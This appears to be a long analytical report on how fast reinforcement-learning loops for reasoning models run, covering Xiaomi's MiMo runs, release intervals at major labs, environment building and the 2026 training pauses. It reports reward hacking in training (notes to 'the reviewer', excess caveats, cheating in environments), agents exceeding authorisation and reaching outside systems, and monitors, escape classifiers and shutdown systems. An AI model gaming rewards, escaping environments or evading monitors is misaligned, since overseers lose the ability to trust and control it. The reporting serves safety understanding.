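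Coding made up about two-thirds of the training tasks, so DeepSWE tests skills close to those the models practised. Scores also rose, though not steadily, on a test of office work across several applications and on Xiaomi's own visual coding test. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi trained a model with four sets of scaffolding and tested it with three others. Its average DeepSWE score with those three rose from about 50 to 66 per cent, which makes it unlikely that the model had only learned the quirks of its training setup.

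The run does not settle the dispute over Ord's estimate, because Xiaomi's RL cost about a fifth as much as its pretraining, which is still in the range where Ord expects RL to be good value.

### Does the base model set a limit?

Continued RL on the same base model may eventually stop improving it. The model learns nothing from a task when all its rollouts fail, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the tasks that most need new ways of reasoning. With 16 rollouts per task, as in Xiaomi's run, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6 per cent chance of solving it even once.

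Researchers look for this limit with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A base model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it within 128 attempts. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up with the RL-trained model given enough attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that RL-trained models outperformed their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models did as well or better when given many. The paper concludes that current RL methods don't extend a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can already do. It suggests that better exploration, or training over many turns in an environment, might change this.

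*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) later examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5 per cent. These were easy problems, and much of the improvement from short RL runs was in the format of the answers. Longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

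*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives the clearest evidence that RL can teach a model to solve problems the base model can't. A 4-billion-weight model failed every puzzle in one artificial family, even with 128 attempts at each. After RL in several stages on 742 similar puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles. But the result covers only one narrow family of puzzles, and the training had to be designed to get past the initial lack of successes.

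Cheng and colleagues found that after RL on mathematics, their model usually did better than the base model with one attempt at a mathematics problem but worse with 1,024. On BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, its success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 compared with the base model's 3.24. Yet about 13 per cent of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of those strategies would probably have appeared in a larger sample, so they may have been rare rather than new.

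In chess, researchers can see how RL changes a model's choices by calculating the probability the model gives to every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, RL on easy puzzles mostly raised the probability of correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three. It also made wrong moves more likely. Scores with a single attempt rose throughout, while scores with 16 attempts hardly changed for the larger models.

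These results fit a practical limit on RL better than an absolute one. RL can make a rare solution common if the model happens to find it, or if easier tasks lead up to it, but it may also suppress other solutions. The gains can be valuable even without new solutions. A programmer who needs a working patch benefits when a model that used to succeed one time in four succeeds nearly every time, because few people will read 64 answers to find one that works.

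The base model still affects how much each further run improves performance. In the chess experiments, models with better pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL, and those pretrained on more data also improved faster during RL. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, across 14 checkpoints pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

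### Longer runs for the same gain

Repeating a run at the same size only doubles the total RL compute. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is close to what Ord read off OpenAI's charts, the second run would add 4.5 points, the third 2.6 and the fourth 1.9.

Each run has to be longer than the last to produce the same gain. Suppose the first run takes six days, each later run continues from the previous weights on the same number of processors, and the developer wants 5 more points each time. The second column of figures assumes a slope twice as steep, which a better method might provide.

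| Run | Days at 15 points per tenfold increase | Days at 30 points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 7 | 3 |
| Third | 15 | 4 |
| Fourth | 32 | 6 |
| Fifth | 69 | 9 |

By the fifth run, the loop takes more than two months in the first case but stays under ten days in the second. A developer that restarts from the base model each time has to repeat all the earlier training, so its fifth run would take 129 days in the first case and 28 in the second. Both columns assume a straight-line trend, which would fail near a ceiling like the one in ScaleRL's curve, where no affordable run would add 5 points.

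More processors can shorten the later runs, but finishing the 69-day run in six days would take at least 11 times as many. Developers can instead switch to harder tasks, on which the model can again improve quickly, or to a stronger base model, which can raise both the starting point and the rate of improvement. Either change can keep the run to a week or two, but someone has to build the tasks or pretrain the model first.

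## The time between successive reasoning-model versions

Every RL run whose length is public took less than two weeks. New versions of the leading reasoning models come out much less often than that. The median gap between OpenAI's main releases was 75 days in 2026, down from 105 in 2025, and Anthropic's gaps also became shorter. The dates are public, but the length of a gap depends on which dates one counts from and to.

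### From o1 to o3 in 99, 132 or 216 days

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, 99 days after it released o1-preview. It skipped the name o2 because of trademark concerns. Nathan Lambert reports in *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024) that o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2 to 25 per cent. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o3 scored 76 or 87 per cent depending on how much computing it used, while o1 had reached about 50 per cent in its most expensive form.

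o3 became publicly available on 16 April 2025, 132 days after the full release of o1 and 216 days after o1-preview.

| Count | From | To | Days | Growth per year if each interval brings a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First appearance to first appearance | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | o3 announced, 20 December 2024 | 99 | 4,900 times |
| Full release to full release | o1, 5 December 2024 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 132 | 580 times |
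| First preview to full release | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 216 | 49 times |

The last column matters because OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1. A forecaster who expects the same jump in every interval would predict 100 times more growth per year using the shortest count than using the longest. Epoch AI's forecast used four months, which is close to the middle count.

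The 99-day count compares a September release, which gave customers a model they could use, with a December announcement of test results. OpenAI showed those results for o3 in a form that was far too expensive to sell. On ARC-AGI, o3 made up to 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, and Lambert put the cost at well over $1,000 per puzzle. The charts also labelled the model "tuned" without explanation.

Sceptics raised a second objection at the time, which was that o1 was already old when OpenAI announced it. Press reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve some mathematics problems, and many people took it to be o1's forerunner. OpenAI then waited until it had versions of o1 that were cheap enough to serve to the public. It showed o3 before doing that work, perhaps soon after training it. What matters for the speed of development is when each model was finished:

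time between finished models = time between announcements + o1's delay − o3's delay

If OpenAI had held o1 for 180 days before announcing it and o3 for 30, the two models would have been finished 99 + 180 − 30 = 249 days apart.

The 99-day count is roughly right only if the delays before the two announcements were similar. Its defenders argue that the delays should roughly cancel out because a developer always has unannounced work, but the high cost of running o3 in December suggests that its delay was shorter. The size of the correction is unknown because the Q* reports may describe an early experiment rather than a finished model, and OpenAI has not said when either run ended.

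The April model may also have had more training than the December one. OpenAI used RL to teach o3 when to search the web, run code or examine an image, and rebuilt the data for the model's safety training. OpenAI does not say how much of this work it did during the 117 days between the announcement and the release.

The fairest figure for customers who want to know how often a better model arrives is 132 days, since it is the time between one finished product and the next. None of the three counts measures how long OpenAI took to make o3.

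### Release dates since September 2024

The table below lists the main reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. It leaves out small models, coding-only versions and settings that make an existing model think for longer. The Anthropic entries start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's first reasoning model, and continue with the Opus models.

| Developer | Version | Release date | Days since previous version |
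|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | – |
| | o1 | 5 December 2024 | 84 |
| | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 132 |
| | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 80 to 110 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 23 to 53 |
| | GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |
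| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | – |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 | Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 | 56 on average |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | – |
| | R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 128 |
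| | V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 85 |
| | V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 39 |
| | V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 63 |
| | V4 | April 2026 | 121 to 150 |

OpenAI's dated list covers its releases from July to September 2026, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the date of GPT-6.2 Astra, and a table by Epoch AI gives the date of GPT-5.2. AI News Today gives the exact day for GPT-5.5 but only the month for GPT-5.4. Three of the Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and the Opus 4.6 date comes from The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic introduces the Claude Opus 4.6 model* (2026).

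Counting each interval in the year it ended gives these medians:

| Developer | Median in 2025 (days) | Median in 2026 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 105 | 75 |
| Anthropic | 87 | 57 to 73 |
| DeepSeek | 74 | Too few releases |

OpenAI's 2026 median is 75 days regardless of which day in March GPT-5.4 came out. Anthropic's must be between 57 and 73 days, but can't be given exactly because the table lists only the combined length of the three intervals from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, 169 days.

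The median gap between versions shortened by 29 per cent at OpenAI and by between a sixth and a third at Anthropic. These medians are based on only three or four intervals per company in 2025 and five in 2026, so one unusual release can change them substantially. OpenAI's gaps did not keep shrinking during 2026, since the last one equalled the median.

Before OpenAI merged its reasoning models with its ordinary ones, it made a major update to GPT-4o about every ten weeks. It now releases a new version of its reasoning models about every eleven weeks. Each new version probably improves more than a GPT-4o update did, but the switch to RL on checkable tasks has not visibly sped up OpenAI's release schedule.

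### Several versions at once

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, on 22 September 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol seven days later. A week is too short to research, train and test a model of this kind, so the company almost certainly developed both at the same time.

With Sol in place of Astra, the last three intervals of 2026 would be 75, 7 and 49 days, and OpenAI's median for the year would fall from 75 days to between 62 and 64.

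Anthropic's releases overlap even more. *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* (Constantin, 2026) counts every model the company had launched. The same method gives five releases between 24 July and 9 November, or one every 27 days on average: Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2. But Opus users waited 60 days for a new version, and Fable users between nine and ten weeks.

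A developer can shorten the interval between versions by adding teams, even if each version takes just as long to make. If a version takes 180 days, two teams that start 90 days apart can release one every 90 days, and three teams with evenly spaced starts can release one every 60 days. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew rapidly in 2025 and 2026, so larger staffs and computing budgets could explain some or all of the shorter gaps.

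Overlap can also hide delays. HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară* reports that Anthropic moved the first stages of training its next model from November to January. Anthropic still kept releasing models in the autumn of 2026. Any effect on release dates will appear in 2027.

Names are also an unreliable guide to new versions, because companies choose them for customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI's o3-pro, released on 10 June 2025, was a version of o3 that thought for longer. Counting it separately would split the 113 days between o3 and GPT-5 into intervals of 55 and 58 days. OpenAI also changed GPT-4o's weights several times without changing its name.

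Competition may also affect release dates. A company with a finished model can hold it back for a better moment, or hurry its release because a rival has just launched a model. Either choice changes the interval between versions without any change in the speed of training. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, though this could be a coincidence, since each company now launches something in most months.

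### Which versions share a base model?

A short gap between two versions is evidence of a weeks-long RL loop only if the developer kept the same base model. If the developer also pretrained a new base model, the improvement came partly from pretraining, which may have been under way for months.

For OpenAI, the main evidence is an unconfirmed report by analysts at SemiAnalysis that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o's base. If the report is right and the GPT-5 series includes GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI made six versions from one base in 455 days, or one every 91 days on average. That would be the longest known run of versions from a single base at a leading company.

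Lambert was less sure when OpenAI announced o3. He thought the simplest explanation for such a quick successor was that OpenAI had scaled up the same design and training method. But the reported cost of the ARC-AGI test was also consistent with a base model two to five times as large, and he wondered whether OpenAI had used Orion, a large new model it was then developing. The cost proved to be weak evidence because it was based on provisional prices. By April, OpenAI expected o3 to be cheaper than o1 for most real uses. This better fits a base model of similar size, though a company can also lower its prices for other reasons.

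DeepSeek's versions are easier to trace because the company publishes weights and reports. R1 and R1-0528 both started from V3-Base. V3.1 and V3.2 came from the same base after further pretraining, partly to handle longer texts. DeepSeek thus released five versions from one family of weights in 315 days. V4 had a newly pretrained base and took longer to arrive than almost any other version in the table. The longer gap is weak evidence, from a single case, that the company had to wait for pretraining.

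Anthropic does not say which Claude models share a base, but a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has seen little or no text about the world, gives a hint. TecAdmin gives Fable 5.2 a cutoff of June 2026, the month Fable 5 came out, so Anthropic must have trained Fable 5.2 on text that was too recent for Fable 5. Whether it pretrained a new base or trained an old one on more text, it did more than repeat the RL stage. A change from 5 to 5.2 therefore does not guarantee that the base stayed the same.

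### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

Cursor provides the clearest public example of a developer reusing a base model. It released Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 in May, and built both on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot confirmed its role in Composer 2 in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), and Cursor says Composer 2.5 uses the same checkpoint.

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after testing how well candidate models knew programming, tracked a program's changing state and predicted Cursor's own code. It also considered how efficiently each would run. Cursor then continued the pretraining, mostly on code. It spent most of the compute for this stage on passages of 32,000 tokens, then ran a shorter phase with passages of up to 256,000 tokens and a brief round of fine-tuning. In the final stage, RL, the model saw each task only once, and harder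 tasks became more common later in the run.

Cursor had good reason to use the same base again. During Composer 2's RL run, the average score rose, and so did the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. This result, unlike those of some pass@k studies, suggests that Composer 2 was still learning new solutions. The evidence comes from Cursor's own tests and doesn't show how far the improvement could continue.

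*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor repeated the recipe for Composer 2.5 but changed the tasks and the feedback. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, because the model learns to solve most of its training problems as RL proceeds. In one method for making new tasks, an AI agent takes a working program that has tests and removes a feature while keeping the rest of the program working. Composer has to rebuild the feature, and the original tests check its work.

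The new feedback method deals with small mistakes in long rollouts. Suppose Composer tries to use a tool that does not exist, recovers, and completes the task after hundreds more steps. The final reward barely reflects the mistake. Cursor's software therefore inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, just before the faulty step and calculates what the model would probably have done with that help. It then trains the model to behave that way without the hint.

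Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 is substantially better than Composer 2, especially on long tasks. The new version ranked third on an independent index of coding agents by the testing company Artificial Analysis. A developer can therefore make a noticeably better version in about two months without changing the base model.

RL may not account for all of the improvement, because Cursor also continued the pretraining for both versions. In one experiment, Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by the same fine-tuning and RL run. The better the model had become at predicting code, the higher its reward after a fixed number of RL steps. Cursor has not published a test that separates the effects of continued pretraining and RL for Composer 2.5.

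A developer can replace its base model without slowing its releases. Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5 between Composer 1.5 in February and Composer 2 in March, a gap no longer than the one between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. It could switch this quickly because Moonshot had already spent the time and money on pretraining.

### How quickly the lead changes hands

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Since February 2024, the median model to reach the top of the index has stayed there for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and the next-longest lead was o1's, at just over three months.

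Seven weeks is shorter than the typical version interval at either OpenAI or Anthropic because several companies are competing for the lead. If three companies each released a model every 12 weeks, evenly spaced, and every new model was the best so far, each model would lead for four weeks. A fourth company on the same schedule would reduce that to three weeks without any company releasing models more often.

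Releasing new versions quickly does not guarantee that a developer will take the lead. DeepSeek's median gap between versions in 2025 was shorter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, yet every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The choice of index also affects which model ranks first. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as state of the art in several fields. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it second on its own index, behind Claude Fable 5.1. When two models are that close, a small change in the tests or their weighting can determine whether an index shows a change of leader.

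## The work and the stoppages between runs

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.5 in late April 2026 and MiMo-V2.6 in late September, about 147 days later. The final RL run for the Pro model took less than six of those days, or about 4 per cent. On 17 September, midway through MiMo-V2.6's run, MiMo team leader Luo Fuli wrote that the team had spent nearly half a year studying how far RL could scale.

The 147 days are the interval between versions. The development cycle was probably longer, because V2.6's training software builds on systems Xiaomi wrote for an earlier model. If Xiaomi did its work in sequence, halving the length of the run would have brought the release forward by three days, compared with ten weeks for halving everything else.

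### Preparing the base model

When the run began, the new model was already far better than its predecessor. On DeepSWE, the test of long programming jobs, *MiMo-V2.6* reports 19.0 per cent for the previous Pro model and 58.4 per cent for the new one before RL added its 14 points. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from earlier stages of training. Those stages may have benefited from RL too, since SemiAnalysis reports that developers save the attempts from old RL runs and use them in later mid-training.

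During mid-training, Xiaomi mixed examples of agents doing coding, research, visual and general tasks with ordinary text, code, images, video and audio. It spent most of the compute on passages of up to 256,000 tokens and then extended the limit to a million. A short round of supervised fine-tuning followed.

Xiaomi also changed the optimizer, the procedure that turns the loss into changes to the weights. It had pretrained the model with AdamW, a common optimizer, but in early RL experiments AdamW became less efficient as batches grew. Xiaomi therefore switched most of the network to a variant of Muon, a newer optimizer. Other researchers had found that switching after pretraining could make a model worse, so Xiaomi made the change during mid-training and watched the loss, which showed no sudden rise.

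Xiaomi needed trial RL runs to discover that the optimizer was a problem, and it fixed the problem in a stage that comes before RL. A developer that learns something like this from a trial has to prepare the base model again before it can start the real run.

### Building the tasks

Pro's run used 1,568 tasks in each of its 30 steps. If no task appeared twice, the run used about 47,000 tasks, roughly 32,000 of them in coding, and Xiaomi needed extra tasks to replace those that proved far too easy or too hard.

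Xiaomi made some of its coding tasks by collecting pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, and asking the model to make the same changes. Employees contributed requests from their everyday work, and AI agents wrote tests for them. Other agents read existing programs, picked out a function and wrote a task that required the model to recreate it. For longer tasks, agents added requirements and made the parts depend on each other.

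Most pull requests can't be turned into training tasks. SemiAnalysis describes the filtering behind SWE-rebench, a public collection of Python tasks. The process starts with 450,000 pull requests and keeps those that include tests, describe the problem well enough and meet several other conditions. Software then sets up each program and runs the tests. At least one test must fail before the change and pass after it, and the change must not break anything that worked. This leaves 21,336 tasks, or about one for every 21 pull requests. Developers can get more tasks from the same programs by having a language model introduce bugs.

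Office work is harder to simulate than coding because the model needs files, databases and working software. Xiaomi had AI agents build local imitations of real applications, including their error messages, so that thousands of attempts could run without contacting an outside service. One agent planned each simulated workplace, others filled it with documents and records, and another checked that names, dates and figures agreed. This produced thousands of environments.

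Many developers buy environments instead. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling them in January 2026 and put the usual price of a copied website at about $20,000. OpenAI had bought hundreds of these websites for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate websites. At that price, two hundred would cost $4 million, about 1.5 times the cost of Pro's entire RL run, but OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

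Prices are easier to find than building times. The best public clue to building times is the length of contracts with the doctors, lawyers, accountants and other specialists who write tasks, reference answers and grading rules. SemiAnalysis says these contracts typically last at least three months. That is at least 15 times as long as Xiaomi's run, though specialists can work on tasks for the next model while the current one is training.

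Some future environments may also make the run itself slow and expensive. A biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and many take days. At only $100 per attempt, the 750,000 attempts in Pro's run would cost $75 million.

### Checking the tasks

A faulty test trains the model toward the wrong behavior, so Xiaomi had to check the graders as well as the tasks. It ran each coding task's tests eight times to see whether the result changed. A coding agent then attempted the task four times, and an auditing agent read the attempts and independently judged which were correct. Passing attempts that the auditor judged wrong suggested that the tests were too weak, while failing attempts that it judged correct suggested that the tests were too strict or that the environment had broken.

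Four attempts at each of 32,000 coding tasks would be 128,000 attempts, about a sixth as many as in the run itself. This part of the preparation is close to an RL run without the weight updates.

Xiaomi also assigned an AI agent to look for ways to cheat. The company had already removed leftover files that might reveal solutions and cut off network access, but the agent found many weaknesses it had missed. Staff fixed these and ran the agent again, which found more, and they repeated the process until it could no longer cheat in any of the environments. There was still confirmed cheating in the final run. It occurred in less than 2 per cent of attempts, but that could amount to nearly 15,000 of them.

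American laboratories have had the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, during the RL run for Mythos Preview, the model started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to its answers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The run must therefore have lasted more than three days, a rare clue to the length of a main RL run at a leading American company.

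By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and flaws were accumulating faster than staff could fix them. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that manages them. The company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or incorrect settings. Staff had to repair and recertify each of these before it could enter another training run.

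Anthropic later found that faulty environments had stayed in use after that month because some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

To see how much these faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that either had allowed cheating in earlier runs or looked likely to allow it. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model was far more likely to take harmful actions to complete its task than before this training, and more likely than the company's public models. This is good evidence that bad environments can cause dangerous behaviour, but the experiment concentrated faults that would normally be scattered among many sound tasks. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour.

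### Trial runs and the stage after RL

Some faults appear only during training, such as the imbalance that built up over 20 steps of RL on the Pro model before Xiaomi froze the router.

To find the cause, Xiaomi took the weights from step 20 and restored only the router's original values. The balance returned almost to normal, and the benchmark scores stayed the same. The fault was therefore in the router, but it had not yet affected the scores, so a team watching only those would have missed it.

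If those 20 steps were the same size as the final run's, they took about three and a half days and cost about $1.75 million. That is two-thirds of the final run's cost, spent to learn one thing about one component. Xiaomi's smaller experiments on grading and scaffolding would add to the total.

After RL, Xiaomi trained the model to match several specialist models, each strong in a different area. The model wrote its own answers, and the relevant specialist supplied a training signal for every token. This let Xiaomi add skills that are hard to grade automatically, such as scientific research and developing long games, but the company first had to train the specialists, some with RL and others by fine-tuning on examples. Pro's DeepSWE score was 71.9 per cent after this stage, slightly below its score at the end of RL.

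### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some RL training because of safety concerns, after AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. In some cases, the agents gained access to other organisations' computer systems.

| Company | What stopped | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
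| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 18 August; restarted 28 August | At least 10 days |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most advanced models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week pause and the hold on the largest run. Its later account, *Path to Astra*, gave the restart date as 28 August. OpenAI also restricted other research. Right after the July incident, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let work resume case by case.

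The September pause lasted 11 days or six, depending on the starting date. OpenAI's figure of 11 days, quoted by The Tribune, counts from the incident on 20 September. The six-day figure counts from Friday 25 September. The Norwegian publication Teknisk Ukeblad reported in *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* that OpenAI decided to pause training a few hours after a company disclosure that day. OpenAI may have stopped the affected run first and the rest of its training later.

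Anthropic paused a narrower set of work, and RL continued in its other environments. Most of the affected training had resumed by the time of the announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong commentary, argues that neither company fully paused, but that stopping the higher-risk environments was probably much more expensive for Anthropic than its separate pause in cybersecurity testing.

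OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about four times as long as Xiaomi's whole run, but the company kept releasing models. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 16 days after announcing the first pause. It postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety requirements, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after a gap no longer than its median gap between releases that year.

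### What the companies required before restarting

For its August restart, OpenAI tightened the isolation of any job that runs model-written code and restricted network access so that no single failure would give a job access to the internet. It applied the strictest rules to Astra and to all cybersecurity work. The company also wanted results from smaller training runs and tests of the models' behavior before the largest run could begin, which adds another round of trials to the development cycle.

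OpenAI expanded its monitoring too. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. The rule covers all RL training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol models.

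OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers, though it says the figure varies a lot between jobs. In an RL run, that inference is mainly the generation of attempts, which cost $1.15 million for Xiaomi's Pro model. Monitoring at that rate would have added about $230,000, or 9 per cent, to the cost of the run. If it used the same processors, it would also have made the run somewhat longer. The added expense and time would be modest compared with those of a two-week pause.

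Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to get out of a training environment. It adapted the design from a classifier it had made for evaluations, because a model that loses reward during training whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor. Part of the pause was still in force on 31 August because some environments were awaiting human review and others were awaiting an improved classifier.

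Before restarting in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. It also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), barred internet access during training. On 22 October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several further weaknesses from their review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

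In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping jobs. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes how it works. Every research job has an identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before producing output. When staff or an automated monitor triggers a stop, Control Room denies the job's requests, and the model stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every model it controls stops. Any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved explanation of why the job is safe.

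### Can oversight keep up?

Human review could limit how fast the loop runs. AI agents can help produce environments in bulk, but at Anthropic in the spring, people still decided whether the flagged ones were sound. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 cases a week and the monitors flag a tenth of all new environments. At 1,000 new environments a week, the reviewers keep up. At 2,000, the backlog grows by 100 cases a week and exceeds 800 after a two-month cycle. The company must then slow down, accept weaker checks or automate the reviewers' work.

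Repairs between runs have also been incomplete. OpenAI restarted its largest run under its new rules on 28 August, and the next incident came 23 days later. In a September statement, the company said that it "cannot assume" safety will advance as quickly as capability, and that more capable models may be harder to monitor. Exame, citing Axios interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, reports that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had become harder to control in internal tests.

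On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a limit to their models' capability and stay below it until they can monitor the models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Such a limit is hard to define. One measure he suggested is how well a model predicts text, but RL can make a model more capable without changing the score it got in pretraining.

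The opposing case is that developers did stop, and that RL is easy to interrupt. The software saves checkpoints, so Anthropic could discard three days of training without losing the rest of the run. Environments are separate, so a company can withdraw the risky ones and continue with the others. OpenAI also says its monitor caught the September incident. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes her view that pacing means taking as long as needed to meet a reasonable safety standard. Axios added that, given market pressure, nothing guarantees the companies will take that time.

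The pauses are strong evidence that a company can stop an RL run, restart it and still release new models on its usual schedule. They are weaker evidence that it will know when to stop, and a shutdown that takes 35 seconds helps only after a monitor or a person has noticed the fault. Anthropic spotted the February problem during training and acted within days, but the summer pauses came only after agents had caused trouble outside the companies' own systems.

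Outsiders also have little way to check that a pause happened. When Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run from November to January, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted better security and alignment first (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, but concedes that the company had mentioned the delay in its share-offering documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

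Others think the delays are far too short, including Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He responded to Amodei the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

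Anthropic has added a delay to the loop. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. OpenAI and Anthropic now release new versions about every two to two and a half months, so a wait that long could last until the next version is ready.

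## Whether each run speeds up the next

Anthropic's 14-day wait makes sense only if a new model would speed up work on its successor. If it would, the length of an RL loop matters well beyond one company's release schedule, because each round could make the next one faster or better. The argument has four premises:

1. An RL run produces a model that is better at AI research.
2. The developer uses that model to prepare the next run.
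3. The model's help makes the next run happen sooner or produce a better result.
4. A shorter cycle therefore lets such gains compound more often each year.

Xiaomi put this idea in the title of its *MiMo-V2.6* paper, which presents RL on complex tasks as a concrete path to recursive self-improvement. People use that term in very different ways. In a July 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers point out that some people mean any feedback from models to their own development, while others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or development that no longer needs people. The four premises could all be true even if the feedback is quite weak.

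### Better at which kind of research?

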